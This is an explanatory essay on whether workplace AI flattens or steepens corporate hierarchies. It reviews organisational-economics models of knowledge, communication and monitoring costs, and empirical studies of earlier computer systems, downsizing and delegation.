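# Does workplace AI make company hierarchies flatter or steeper?

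## What a company hierarchy is and how it is measured

A company hierarchy is the chain of jobs through which the people at the top of a firm direct the work of everyone else. Frontline workers serve customers, write software or assemble goods. Managers above them assign and check the work, settle disputes and pass problems they cannot resolve to the level above. A chief executive is responsible for the whole company. Scholars have argued since the early decades of office computing about whether information technology shortens this chain. The debate has revived because many companies are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) while cutting managers.

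In a survey of 15,000 professionals by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, about 41% said their company had trimmed management layers in the previous year (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*). This is a share of employees rather than companies, so large employers probably weigh heavily in it, and it does not show why companies cut the layers. Goldman also describes the trend as far from mainstream so far and concentrated in technology-minded firms.

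People use "flatter" to mean either that a company has fewer bosses or that its ordinary employees have more say, and one can happen without the other. One of Goldman's interviewees, Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe, argues that thanks to AI "CEOs know things as fast as anyone in the team". If so, a firm may need fewer managers to pass information upward, but that gives little reason to expect the team to make more decisions. Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam (2026), in *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, point out that "less hierarchical" is also ambiguous, since it can mean fewer managers per employee, fewer layers, or more decisions made lower down. In the strict sense, a flatter firm has fewer layers and more people under each manager, and a steeper firm has the reverse. Either kind of firm may place its decisions at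 any level.

"Workplace AI" is just as loose a term. Predictive systems estimate something from data, such as which customer will leave or which machine will fail. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022), which followed US firms from 2010 to 2018, describes AI as a prediction technology of this kind. Generative AI, in wide workplace use since late 2022, produces text, code or images on request. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, and Goldman describes them as taking over reporting and coordination. Algorithmic management is software that assigns, monitors, evaluates or disciplines workers, as supervisors used to do. Evidence about one of these tools may not apply to another, because a forecasting tool used by a clerk adds to what the clerk knows, while monitoring software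 adds to what the manager knows.

### Layers, spans and manager share

A layer is a group of jobs of similar rank and responsibility between the frontline and the chief executive. A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to them. For a workforce of a given size, managers' spans largely determine the number of layers.

If every manager has five direct reports, a firm with 10,000 frontline workers needs about 2,500 managers in six layers: 2,000 supervisors, 400 managers above them, then layers of 80, 16 and about three, and a chief executive. If each manager has ten reports instead, the firm needs 1,111 managers in four layers of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. In general, a firm with N frontline workers and a span of s direct reports per manager needs roughly N/(s − 1) managers, and the number of layers is log N divided by log s, rounded up. Doubling the span from five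 to ten removes more than half of the managers in this firm but only a third of the layers.

Cutting managers is therefore different from delayering, which means removing one or more whole layers. A firm of the same size that widens its spans from seven to nine cuts about 400 of its 1,670 managers but still has five layers. Real firms are less regular, with wide spans in a call centre and narrow ones in a legal department. Gulati and colleagues draw two firms of ten people, each with five managers, that differ in both layers and average span. Five managers can form a single chain of command, or four of them can report directly to the fifth.

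Manager share is the percentage of employees who are managers. It is 20% in the firm with spans of five and 10% in the firm with spans of ten. Manager share can fall even when the number of managers rises. If a company grows from 10,000 employees with 1,000 managers to 15,000 employees with 1,200 managers, its manager share falls from 10% to 8% without anyone being dismissed.

### Who decides

A decision right is the recognised power to settle a given kind of question, such as whom to hire, what price to charge or whether to refund a customer. Centralisation moves decision rights, or their use in practice, towards the top of the firm, and decentralisation moves them towards the frontline. Holding a right and using it are distinct because a person can hold a right and hardly use it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority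 and the effective control over decisions real authority. Their examples include top executives who often rubber-stamp projects their divisions propose.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The superior has formal authority and can overrule any proposal. With probability E, she learns what the projects are worth and picks her favourite. If she learns nothing but the subordinate has learned what they are worth, which happens with probability e, she does best to accept his proposal, as long as their interests do not conflict too much, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. The subordinate therefore decides, in effect, with probability (1 − E) × e.

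Suppose the subordinate is informed 90% of the time. If his superior is informed 80% of the time, he makes 18% of the decisions. If she is informed only 20% of the time, he makes 72% of them, even though the company's rules have not changed. In the full model, his share would rise further because he would investigate harder, knowing that she will overrule him less often. Aghion and Tirole give a wide span of control as one reason a superior might be poorly informed, because with more people to watch, she has less time for each.

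That is a reasonable argument for expecting a flatter firm to be more decentralised, but it assumes that superiors do not use the shorter chain to inform themselves better, and some do. Julie Wulf and co-authors studied large American companies that had removed layers, and Organizations and Markets' *The Myth of the Flattening Hierarchy* (2013) quotes their main finding: "flattened firms exhibited more control and decision-making at the top". Chief executives had made more functional heads, such as those for finance, personnel and computing, report directly to them. In interviews they said they had flattened their firms to get "closer to the businesses", and records of their time showed them paying more attention to internal matters. Firms also paid division managers less once functional heads had joined the top team, which Wulf and co-authors read as a sign that decisions had moved up. Pay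 is indirect evidence of this, but the interviews and time records support the same conclusion.

A flat firm can be one in which the chief executive decides more, or one in which staff largely manage themselves, as enthusiasts imagine. Gulati and colleagues mention two firms of the second kind, the video-game company Valve and the Dutch home-nursing organisation Buurtzorg. Staff at both use software to communicate, keep records and see one another's work.

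Steep firms vary just as much in how centralised they are. Aghion and Tirole point to Du Pont, General Motors and Standard Oil, which chose a more decentralised structure after expanding into many lines of production. Companies of that size still had many layers, and the right to make decisions went to managers well above the factory floor, so "decentralised" here describes the relation between headquarters and the divisions. A retail chain would be both steep and centralised if a shop assistant had to ask the shop manager before giving a refund, the shop manager had to ask the regional manager before marking down stock, and the regional manager had to ask head office before changing a price.

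### Counting layers

Surveys and personnel records are the most direct way to measure a company's hierarchy. They can show who reports to whom with little error, but they cover few companies, as Ewens and Giroud note in *Corporate Hierarchy* (2025) when reviewing earlier work. The main American survey, by the consulting firm Hewitt Associates, covers about 300 firms between 1986 and 1999. It records how many managers report to the chief executive and to other senior executives, but nothing further down.

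Government employment records cover far more firms, and their occupation codes let researchers sort workers into ranks. Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg divided the employees of French manufacturers into layers this way in *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*. As expected in a hierarchy, the typical worker in a higher layer earns more, and the typical firm has fewer people there. But occupation codes yielded at most four levels in the studies that Ewens and Giroud reviewed, so a company that went from nine layers to seven might appear not to have changed. The codes are also meant to describe tasks, so outside management posts they seldom indicate who ranks above whom.

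Online career profiles are another source, because data companies label each job title by seniority. Babina and colleagues used profiles that the data company Cognism had sorted into junior, middle and senior roles. The profiles covered 42% of US employment in 2010 and 63% in 2018. If junior staff post their profiles later than their bosses do, that growth alone could change the apparent mix of ranks. Gulati and colleagues used seniority labels from Revelio Labs and counted the top two of four levels as managers. That leaves out first-line supervisors, who make up 2,000 of the 2,500 managers in the firm with spans of five. It can also count a senior research scientist who supervises nobody as a manager.

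The most elaborate method infers layers from the moves that people make between jobs. If many employees go from job B to job A and hardly any go back, A probably ranks higher. Huitfeldt, Kostøl and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Labor Markets*, turned this idea into a procedure that a computer can run on thousands of firms:

1. Link any two jobs in the firm between which somebody has moved. A set of linked jobs forms an internal labour market, and a firm may have several.
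2. Remove flukes. If one secretary became a financial manager in a firm where accountants and analysts normally fill that post, the procedure cuts the link. The test is whether a single worker's move holds two parts of the network together while making up less than 10% of the moves into or out of the jobs concerned.
3. Rank the jobs so that as few moves as possible run downwards. The computer starts from a rough order, swaps pairs of jobs at random, and keeps every swap that does not add downward moves. Where several orders do equally well, it averages them.
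4. Group jobs with nearly equal ranks into levels. The less certain the ranks, the fewer the levels.

For example, suppose that technicians and planners have both become supervisors, one technician has become a planner, and one planner has become a technician. Supervisor is the top job. Exactly one move runs downwards whether technician is placed above planner or below it, so the two orders are equally good. Averaging the ranks from both orders gives technician and planner 1.5 each, which puts them in the same level.

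Huitfeldt and colleagues applied the procedure to 3,611 large private firms in Norway, using occupation codes that distinguish about 6,000 jobs. About half of the firms had three to five levels, and the longest ladder had 66. A chain of command that long is hard to believe. The 18 levels found in their example firm, a manufacturer that employed about 500 people at a time, raise the same doubt. The firm's human resources director and tax director did not appear on any ladder because it had filled those posts from outside. The method recovers a ladder of promotions, which resembles the lines of reporting but is not the same.

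Its results also depend heavily on the data. Ewens and Giroud applied it to the online résumés of about seven million employees at some 3,100 US public companies and found an average of about ten layers. In a revised version, with 18.1 million résumés and 3,454 companies, they put the average at six. Comparisons between firms within one dataset are safer than any absolute count, and the paper's much-cited link between AI adoption and flatter firms depends on such comparisons.

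Changes over time are even harder to detect. In the earlier version, only 18% of companies changed their number of layers between 2016 and 2023, and three-quarters of those changes were increases. The average number of layers across companies still fell, but much of that fall probably came from companies entering and leaving the sample rather than removing layers.

### Measuring decision rights

None of these headcount measures shows who has the right to make which decisions. A company could take away every shop manager's power over prices without changing its number of layers, its spans of control or its share of managers.

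Researchers mostly rely on surveys to find out who makes decisions in a company. They typically ask someone in the middle of the hierarchy whether they can hire a full-time employee without approval from head office, and how much they can spend before they need a signature. The researchers turn the answers into a score and compare it across firms, as Nicholas Bloom and co-authors did with plant managers in a study of earlier computer systems. Concrete questions help because people usually know what needs a signature, even though they may disagree about what "autonomy" means.

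Job advertisements are a cheaper source of data than surveys, and millions of them are available. Gulati and colleagues looked in advertisements for non-managerial jobs for words that suggest work without close supervision. However, advertisements show what sort of recruit a firm wants and give only indirect evidence of what it will let the recruit decide.

Survey questions about who is allowed to make a decision measure formal authority and can miss what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, which is effective control over the decision. For example, a shop manager who is allowed to set prices but always accepts the pricing software's suggestion can truthfully answer that the decision is hers.

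## How knowledge and communication costs shape a hierarchy

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the person who has the information often ends up deciding. That leaves open why a company would want that person to be a frontline worker or a manager. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, offers an explanation based on the cost of learning. Workers keep meeting problems they may not know how to solve, and finding out who does know can be costly. Garicano showed that a hierarchy is then a natural arrangement, in which workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and specialists above them learn to solve the rarer or harder ones.

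A customer who calls a bank about a missing payment cannot tell whether any clerk could trace it or only an expert in foreign transfers. The bank could train every clerk in everything, but most of them would seldom use the rarer knowledge. It is cheaper to have a clerk answer first and pass unusual cases to an expert, but the experts then spend their time on clerks' questions instead of on customers.

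### Workers who ask and managers who answer

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, reduced this idea to one layer of workers and one of managers, before testing it on manufacturing plants. Their version works as follows:

1. Each worker faces one unit of problems per period, and somebody in the firm has to solve them all before the worker's output is worth anything.
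2. The problems lie on a scale from 0 to 1, with the most common first. A worker who has learned everything up to a point z can settle a share F(z) of the problems that come up. The point z measures the worker's autonomy.
3. Learning up to z costs a·z, where a is the knowledge cost.
4. The worker escalates the remaining share, 1 − F(z), to a manager who can solve anything. Each question takes up h of the manager's time, which is the communication cost.
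5. A manager costs K, made up of a salary and the expense of the manager's own training.

The firm chooses z to make the cost per worker as low as possible:

a·z + h(1 − F(z))·K

A worker with knowledge z solves a share F(z) of her problems and asks a manager about the rest. Each question takes a fraction h of the manager's time, so the manager spends h(1 − F(z)) of her time on each worker and can supervise 1/(h(1 − F(z))) workers. Workers learn the most common problems first because this reduces the number of questions. If they knew the rare problems and managers knew the common ones, the firm could save time by swapping what the two groups know. The worker's wage is the same whatever z is, so it does not affect the choice of z.

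A firm minimizes its costs by training workers until learning one more problem costs as much as the manager's time it saves. Suppose that F(z) = 2z − z², so that the most common half of the scale accounts for 75% of problems. Let K be 1 and let a and h both be 0.4. Training workers in everything would cost 0.4 per worker, and leaving them untrained would cost the same in managers' time. The cheapest choice is z = 0.5, which costs 0.2 in training and 0.1 in managers' time. Workers then solve 75% of problems, and each manager has a span of 10.

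### When one of the costs falls

If the cost of knowledge falls by a quarter, to a = 0.3, the firm trains its workers further. They settle 86% of problems, and because they ask for help less often, the span widens to about 18. If the cost of communication falls by a quarter instead, to h = 0.3, the firm trains its workers less and relies more on their asking for help. They settle only 56% of problems, and the span narrows to 7.5.

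In an earlier draft under the same title, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) gave one example of faster communication and one of easier access to information. A century ago, an ambassador to a distant country could decide matters of war and peace because asking the government at home took too long. Faster communication moved those decisions back to the capital. By contrast, nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once required a highly skilled physician, because the information they need is easier to get.

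Both results for autonomy are general. Workers make more of the decisions themselves when knowledge is easier to acquire, and they pass more of them up to managers when communication is easier. Making knowledge easier for workers to acquire also always widens the manager's span, but easier communication can widen or narrow it. Each question takes less of the manager's time, which lets her look after more people, but each of them asks more questions. In the example above, the extra questions take more time than she saves on each one, so her span narrows.

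A different mix of problems reverses the result. Suppose the common half of the scale still accounts for 75% of problems, but all the problems within each half are equally frequent. At the original costs, workers learn exactly the common half, and the span is again 10. When h falls to 0.3, it is still worth learning only the common problems, so workers ask for help no more often than before and the span widens to about 13. Lower communication costs may therefore flatten a firm whose work divides sharply into routine and unusual cases, but steepen one whose cases range gradually from easy to hard.

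In a firm with 10,000 frontline workers, increasing each manager's direct reports from 10 to 18 cuts the number of managers from 1,111 to about 600 without removing a layer. Reducing direct reports from 10 to 7.5 instead raises the number of managers to about 1,540 and adds a fifth layer of management.

In this model, workers and managers want the same thing, so "deciding" only means that a worker settles whatever she knows how to settle without asking. This is closer to real authority than to formal authority. If a bank made its clerks much more knowledgeable but still required a supervisor's signature on every refund, their autonomy would not rise as the model implies.

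The effect also depends on who can learn more easily. Bloom and colleagues' model adds a head office above the managers and a second kind of decision, such as whether to hire or invest, which a plant manager can make or pass up to head office. When managers can learn more easily, they make more of these decisions themselves, so head office can oversee more managers. But the firm also relies more on managers' knowledge to solve workers' problems. It trains workers less and has them ask for help more often, so each manager supervises fewer workers.

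The simple example shows the second effect. If a manager costs a quarter less (K = 0.75), workers settle 56% of problems instead of 75%, and the span falls from 10 to 5.6. By this reasoning, giving an AI assistant only to managers could decentralise hiring decisions and centralise shop-floor decisions.

### Pay and the reach of experts

The discussion so far has treated wages as fixed. In *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) let people differ in skill and pay adjust as they form teams. In their model, hierarchies widen differences in knowledge and pay compared with everybody working alone. Less skilled workers have somebody to ask, so they learn relatively less, and they also earn relatively less.

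When communication takes less time, the reward for being at the top increases because an expert can apply the same knowledge more often. In the numerical example, a manager can answer 2.5 questions per period when each takes 0.4 of her time, and 3.3 when each takes 0.3. She therefore uses her knowledge more, even though she supervises fewer workers.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, describe the effect of easier communication as a "shadow of superstars". The best experts earn far more. Pay among the least knowledgeable workers becomes more equal, because what they know matters less when they can easily get help. People in the middle lose, because the top experts used to work only with the best workers and can now work with many people who know little. Making knowledge easier to acquire has the opposite effects on wage inequality.

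American wages have followed roughly this pattern since the mid-1980s. The gap between high earners and the median has grown markedly, while the gap between the median and low earners has narrowed slightly. But other economists attribute the same changes to the effect of computers on routine jobs, many of which were in the middle of the pay scale. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg regard the two explanations as compatible, so it is hard to tell from wage data how much of the change came from how firms organise expertise.

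### Managers as processors of information

Managers do more than answer hard questions, so a firm that needs them less for one purpose because of a new technology may still need them for another. *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) treats managers as information processors with limited capacity. A firm wants to act on its data quickly while employing few processors, and it can save time by having several work in parallel.

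Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, compare small networks of this kind. Suppose four sales reports arrive and each takes an hour to read. One manager working alone needs four hours. If a colleague reads two of the reports while the manager reads the other two, and the manager then spends an hour on the colleague's summary, the firm has its answer in three hours, but the two of them have worked five hours in total. Radner found that the fastest networks have this lopsided form, in which even the top manager reads some raw data, because she would otherwise sit idle waiting for summaries.

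In 1994, Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont derived a more familiar pyramid by assuming that new data arrive constantly. In this pyramid, two subordinates read two reports each, and a boss combines their summaries. Each batch of four reports takes four hours, but the firm can start a new batch every two hours.

If AI let a manager read twice as fast, she could finish all four reports alone in two hours, and the firm would not need her colleagues. Ewens and Giroud treat a reduced need for layers as a prediction of both the knowledge and the information-processing models, but the models differ on who decides. In the information-processing model, information travels up for a decision at the top, so faster processing removes people in between without giving frontline workers any new decisions to make. Greenstein's claim that AI keeps chief executives as well informed as their teams fits this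 model better than it fits Garicano's nurses.

The prediction of fewer layers may not hold for every firm. In Timothy Van Zandt's later models, delay hurts a firm because it ends up acting on stale information. Garicano and Prat note that firms in more turbulent markets should therefore remove layers, since even a perfect summary of out-of-date figures is of little use. But software that shortens the delay makes a long chain less of a handicap, so some firms might keep layers they would otherwise have cut.

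Managers also carry messages between departments. A shared database can give two departments a common language and let them work together without going through central management. But if coordination becomes easier, firms may do more of it. Bloom and colleagues point out that this could give managers a bigger role and fewer direct reports.

### Managers as monitors

An older account starts from the possibility that people do not do what the firm wants. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) traces it to a 1967 model by Oliver Williamson, in which each manager can oversee only a fixed number of people and the firm loses some control at every layer. Williamson had in mind psychology experiments in which a message lost information as people passed it down a line, even though each person believed they had repeated it faithfully. If each of four layers preserves 90% of the firm's potential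 output, 66% is left at the bottom, compared with 81% if each layer preserves 95%.

In Williamson's model, a tall firm becomes more productive when less control is lost between layers. The best number of layers therefore rises, and the firm grows and becomes steeper. This result assumes that the number of people each manager supervises stays fixed. If technology instead lets each manager supervise more people without losing control, a firm of a given size needs fewer layers.

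Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz modeled the monitoring itself in 1978. In their model, a supervisor divides her time equally among her subordinates, so the more she has, the less likely she is to find out how much any one of them has worked. When she catches someone slacking, the firm withholds pay for the missing time. People work less when they are less likely to be checked. The firm can hire more supervisors, but they need supervision too, which is why a hierarchy forms.

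In Yingyi Qian's 1994 model, wider spans require higher wages. If the firm checks a worker with probability 1/s, where s is the supervisor's span, it must pay s times the amount that would compensate the worker for the effort. Otherwise, the risk of losing the wage is too small to make the effort worthwhile. Doubling the span from five to ten therefore doubles the necessary wage. Monitoring software that checks everybody all the time would break this link, so the firm could widen its spans without raising wages.

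A human supervisor can also side with the people she supervises. In Jean Tirole's 1986 model, a worker may bribe the supervisor to hide evidence that would cost him a bonus, so the firm has to reward the supervisor for disclosing it. When records go straight to head office, the supervisor can hide less, which gives the firm another reason to employ fewer supervisors.

Mookherjee notes that supervision by itself includes no responsibility for making decisions. So a company could replace a layer of supervisors with algorithmic management and become flatter without giving frontline workers any more decisions to make.

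Better monitoring can increase or reduce delegation, depending on what it measures. Bloom and colleagues draw on work by Canice Prendergast, who argued that better measures of results encourage firms to delegate, because they can pay people for results and let them choose the method. Better measures of conduct lead firms to delegate less. For example, on-board computers in trucks made it easier to see how carefully drivers drove, and companies responded by delegating less. By the same reasoning, an AI tool that counts how many customer complaints a clerk resolves would encourage delegation, while one that checks whether the clerk follows the script would discourage it.

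### Layers as a promotion ladder

Firms may also keep layers to give employees promotions to work towards. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen, and later James Malcomson, modelled promotion as an incentive, with staff working harder to win a better-paid job. A company that removes a layer loses some of these opportunities for promotion, even if the managers in that layer have little left to do. A firm that relies on this incentive therefore has no direct reason to become flatter when information becomes easier to obtain. It might do so if AI made individual performance easy enough to measure for bonuses to replace promotions.

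Ewens and Giroud found that American companies with more layers keep employees longer and fill more posts by promotion relative to outside hiring, as one would expect if layers serve as a career path. However, they inferred the layers from moves between jobs, so a company that promotes often from within may appear to have more layers partly for that reason.

### Why theory alone cannot predict the effect of AI

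Bloom and colleagues criticised earlier research for treating computers as a single technology, because hardware lowers both knowledge and communication costs. AI raises the same problem, and it can also lower monitoring costs. A bank that gives its clerks a chatbot trained on the rule book lowers their knowledge costs. If it also uses the model to summarise difficult cases for its experts, it lowers communication costs, and if it uses the model to score every call, it lowers monitoring costs.

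In the numerical example, the outcome depends on which cost falls further. If knowledge and communication costs both fall by a quarter, workers still settle 75% of problems because the ratio of the two costs is unchanged, but the span widens from 10 to about 13, making the firm flatter. If knowledge costs fall by a quarter and communication costs fall by half, workers settle 44% of problems and the span narrows to about nine. If knowledge costs fall by half and communication costs fall by a quarter, workers settle 89% of problems and the span triples to 30.

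AI can also solve some of the problems itself, and in some newer models it is a worker or an expert. Bloom and colleagues consider a simpler case, in which a machine takes over the most routine tasks and the boundary between workers and managers stays where it was. If software handled the fifth of the example's scale that contains the most common problems, it would solve 36% of all problems. The workers' share would fall from 75% to 39%, while managers would still take 25%. The managers' span would not change if the firm kept the same number of workers for the same volume of work.

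The same AI model could therefore flatten one bank's hierarchy and steepen another's, depending on whether each bank gave it mainly to clerks, managers or head office.

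## What earlier computer systems did to hierarchies

In 1958, when large companies were installing their first computers, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted in the *Harvard Business Review* that information technology would thin out middle management and return decisions to the top by the 1980s. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, explain the reasoning behind this and similar later forecasts. The forecasters thought middle managers mostly carried information between the top of the firm and its operations, so executives with computers could bypass them in both directions. Most of the remaining middle managers would do more routine work, and a few would rise to top jobs. The firm would look like an hourglass, with some senior managers at the top, few people in the middle, and many clerks and supervisors at the bottom.

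The prediction about the number of managers soon proved wrong. Companies were hiring large numbers of middle managers to run their growing international businesses. The management author Peter Drucker described a twenty-year boom in middle management in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, and wrote, "Very few predictions have been disproven so fast and so completely." In a later essay, *Slimming Management's Midriff*, he added that middle management in many companies had grown three or four times faster than sales. This growth does not show that computers created the jobs, since these companies might have hired even more managers without computers.

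Scholars also disagreed. By 1970 the literature contained "a full spectrum of arguments", according to Zannetos and Sertel in *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures*. Drucker eventually accepted something close to the original forecast. Pinsonneault and Kraemer attribute to him a 1988 prediction that American companies would lose more than 60% of their middle managers within a decade.

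### Who controlled the computers

Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed sixteen studies of computers and middle managers. Seven pointed to fewer middle managers and nine to more, but only eight looked directly at the number of managers. The others looked at changes in managers' work or authority, from which the reviewers inferred the likely effect on the number of managers.

Findings on earlier computer systems differed sharply. Whisler interviewed people at 19 insurance companies and found that computers had reduced the number of levels and centralised decisions. At a shoe manufacturer, computerised planning cut clerical staff by 17% but increased managerial staff by more than 22%. In a study of 254 city, county and state governments, automation was associated with more levels, and decisions seemed to have moved to lower levels. Pinsonneault and Kraemer considered the evidence for an increase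 in middle managers somewhat stronger, but they would not draw a firm conclusion because few of the studies had defined "middle manager".

The location of the computers may explain why the results differed. In a study of 110 New Jersey manufacturers, firms with computers at the plant tended to decentralise decisions, while firms with computers at head office tended to centralise them. Pinsonneault and Kraemer built on this difference, arguing that top managers who control computing use it to replace middle managers, which saves salaries and removes people who can withhold or distort information. In their view, middle managers who control computing use it to gain staff and equipment, because their pay and status depend on the size of their units.

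The effect also depends on what middle managers do. In a centralised firm they mostly pass on information and make routine decisions, which computers can take over. In a decentralised firm they make more decisions that require judgement, and computers that take over their routine work give them more time for those decisions. Pinsonneault and Kraemer therefore expected large cuts in middle management where top managers controlled both computing and other decisions, and growth where middle managers controlled both. Where control was split, they expected small changes in whichever direction suited the people in charge of computing.

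Pinsonneault and Kraemer devised this explanation to fit the earlier studies, so those studies cannot also serve as a test of it. They then examined one highly centralised company, a gas distributor with more than 1,400 employees and seven levels, and found that it had reduced its middle management, as they expected. But the government had deregulated the industry in 1986, ending the company's near-monopoly, and the company's profits fell until 1990. It might have cut managers regardless of what computers it had.

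### Flatter firms and foreign competition

The same difficulty arises on a much larger scale with the downsizing of the 1980s and 1990s. In a follow-up, *Middle Management Downsizing*, Pinsonneault and Kraemer noted that nearly all Fortune 1000 firms claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s, and that many people blamed information technology.

Rajan and Wulf (2006), in *The Flattening Firm*, showed that large American companies had become flatter at the top. They used the Hewitt pay survey to follow more than 300 firms between 1986 and 1999. They measured depth as the number of positions between the chief executive and the division managers, the lowest managers responsible for a business unit's profit. Average depth fell from 1.58 to 1.15 positions, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *The Move from Tall to Flat*. In the 2003 draft of their study, the average number of people reporting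 directly to the chief executive rose from 4.46 in 1986 to 6.70 in 1999.

Changes in the sample do not explain the increase. In the 51 firms that took part every year, direct reports rose even more, from 4.39 to 7.16. Company growth does not explain it either, because the average workforce of these firms fell from 86,000 to 70,000. Leaving out firms that had made large acquisitions made little difference.

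Part of the change came from firms abolishing the post of chief operating officer, which typically sat between the chief executive and the rest of the firm. The number of firms with the post fell by about 20%. In other cases, the chief executive removed the head of a large group and dealt with its units directly. When General Electric split its finance arm into four businesses in 2002, the arm's chairman left and the heads of the four businesses began reporting to General Electric's chief executive, Jeffrey Immelt. "I want more contact with the financial services teams," Immelt said.

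The survey doesn't cover management inside the divisions, so depth as Rajan and Wulf measure it would fall if a company removed a post above the divisions, even if it also added managers inside them.

Guadalupe and Wulf (2010), in *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, used the same survey to test whether competition flattens firms. They studied the effects of the 1989 free trade agreement between Canada and the United States, which began phasing out all tariffs between the two countries. US manufacturers that had been protected by high tariffs on Canadian imports faced a bigger increase in competition than those protected by low tariffs. If competition flattens firms, the hierarchies of the highly protected manufacturers should have flattened more after 1989.

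The trade agreement with Canada flattened American firms. Across 230 manufacturers with 1,524 divisions, a firm with the average tariff of 4% reduced the depth of its divisions by about 0.15 positions, or 11%. Its chief executive gained about 0.32 direct reports, or 6%, which amounts to one extra person for every three firms. When Guadalupe and Wulf moved the start of the agreement to 1988 as a test, they found no effect, so the firms do not seem to have begun flattening in advance. Cuts in Canadian tariffs on American exports did not flatten firms, so the effect came from new rivals at home rather than larger markets abroad.

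In their sample, average depth fell from about 1.5 to 1 and the chief executive's direct reports rose from 4.5 to 7. For a firm with the average tariff, the agreement would therefore account for a little under a third of the fall in depth and about an eighth of the rise in direct reports. Competition was also growing for other reasons, so it may account for more of both changes, but these results leave most of the rise in direct reports unexplained.

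They also provide limited evidence about computers, because comparing industries with one another cancels out whatever affected all of them equally, as falling computer prices did. Guadalupe and Wulf did account for each industry's investment in information technology. Overall investment had no clear relationship with depth, while investment in communications technology was associated with more positions between the chief executive and the divisions. These results don't support the idea that computers flattened hierarchies, but the investment figures covered very broad industries and could have hidden large differences between firms.

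### Where decisions went in the flattened firms

Rajan and Wulf believed that authority had moved down because companies were appointing more division managers as corporate officers, especially where they had abolished the position of chief operating officer. Guadalupe and Wulf were inclined to agree because division managers' pay rose after the trade agreement, which they took as a sign of greater responsibility.

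Wulf and different co-authors later reached the opposite conclusion, that flattened firms made more decisions at the top. The trade study already contained a hint of this, because the number of senior staff reporting to the chief executive, not counting division managers, had also risen.

A new title may bring no new powers, and firms may pay division managers more because tougher competition makes good ones harder to keep. The interviews and time records in Wulf's later work are better evidence than titles and pay, so the second half of the 1958 forecast may have come true in many of these firms. However, competition caused at least some of the flattening.

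Competition does not always have this effect. In *Does Product Market Competition Lead Firms to Decentralize?*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen found that plant managers had more autonomy where competition was stronger. They studied mostly medium-sized manufacturers, far smaller than the firms in the Hewitt survey, and asked about plant managers' power to hire and invest. Competition might lead a large company to have fewer levels of management between its divisions and its chief executive, and a smaller one to let its plants respond to customers without asking permission.

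### Planning software, design software and networks

Bloom and colleagues tested the prediction that easier access to knowledge moves decisions down a hierarchy, while easier communication moves them up. They combined data on which computer systems each firm had with data on who made which decisions there, covering about 950 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. The figures below come from the 2010 draft of their study, and they reported the same overall pattern in the version published in 2014.

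They chose three technologies:

- Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software brings a company's records of production, stock, orders, staff and finance into one database. If a fire closes a supplier of filters, the manager of an exhaust factory can look up the remaining stock and the outstanding orders, and reschedule production without asking head office.
- Computer-aided design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) lets a production team design parts and program the machines that make them. Previously the firm's engineers had to visit the factory to supervise the first production runs.
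- Data networks connect a company's sites, so a plant can quickly send documents and problems to head office.

Bloom and colleagues treated ERP as making it easier for managers to acquire knowledge, CAD/CAM as doing the same for workers, and networks as making communication easier. ERP was harder to classify because it also moves information around the firm, so they surveyed IT managers at 431 companies. About three-quarters agreed that ERP gave top management more and better information, but only about a third agreed that it helped top management communicate faster with employees.

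The survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because its communication question was about messages sent down the hierarchy, while the model is about problems sent up it. Also, in Aghion and Tirole's model, better information at the top reduces the subordinate's real authority, so the finding that ERP informs top managers could support a prediction that it centralises decisions.

#### How they measured autonomy

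In the summer of 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at firms with between 100 and 5,000 employees. They asked how much the manager could invest without permission, and who decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. They scored each of the last three from 1, where head office made all the decisions, to 5, where the plant manager had complete power. Bloom and colleagues put the four answers on a common scale and averaged them.

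The interviewers knew nothing about the firms' performance, and the managers did not know their answers were being scored, which made it harder for either side to steer the results. To measure workers' autonomy, the interviewers asked whether workers or managers set the pace of work and allocated tasks. Bloom and colleagues counted workers as autonomous only if they mostly decided both, which was true at fewer than 8% of firms. These answers came from plant managers, who may have overestimated how much freedom they gave workers.

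#### What they found

The table shows how firms with each technology differed from otherwise similar firms without it.

| Technology | Plant manager's autonomy | Chance that workers are autonomous | Plant manager's span of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | 0.12 standard deviations higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| CAD/CAM | No clear difference | 5 percentage points higher | About 17% wider |
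| Data networks | 0.11 standard deviations lower | 2 points lower, but statistically uncertain | About 5% wider, but statistically uncertain |

When Bloom and colleagues measured networks another way, the estimated fall in workers' autonomy was larger, at about six percentage points, and statistically significant. The number of computers per employee had no clear relationship with the plant manager's autonomy, which they expected because computers make it easier both to find information and to communicate.

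The study's most persuasive evidence is that ERP was associated with more autonomy and networks with less. Firms with ERP were more likely to have networks too, so if modern or well-run firms simply delegated more, both technologies should have been associated with more autonomy. Two other explanations also fit the results poorly. If the software mainly replaced workers in routine tasks, CAD/CAM should have left workers with fewer decisions to make. If networks mainly helped departments coordinate without going through head office, they should have given plant managers more autonomy.

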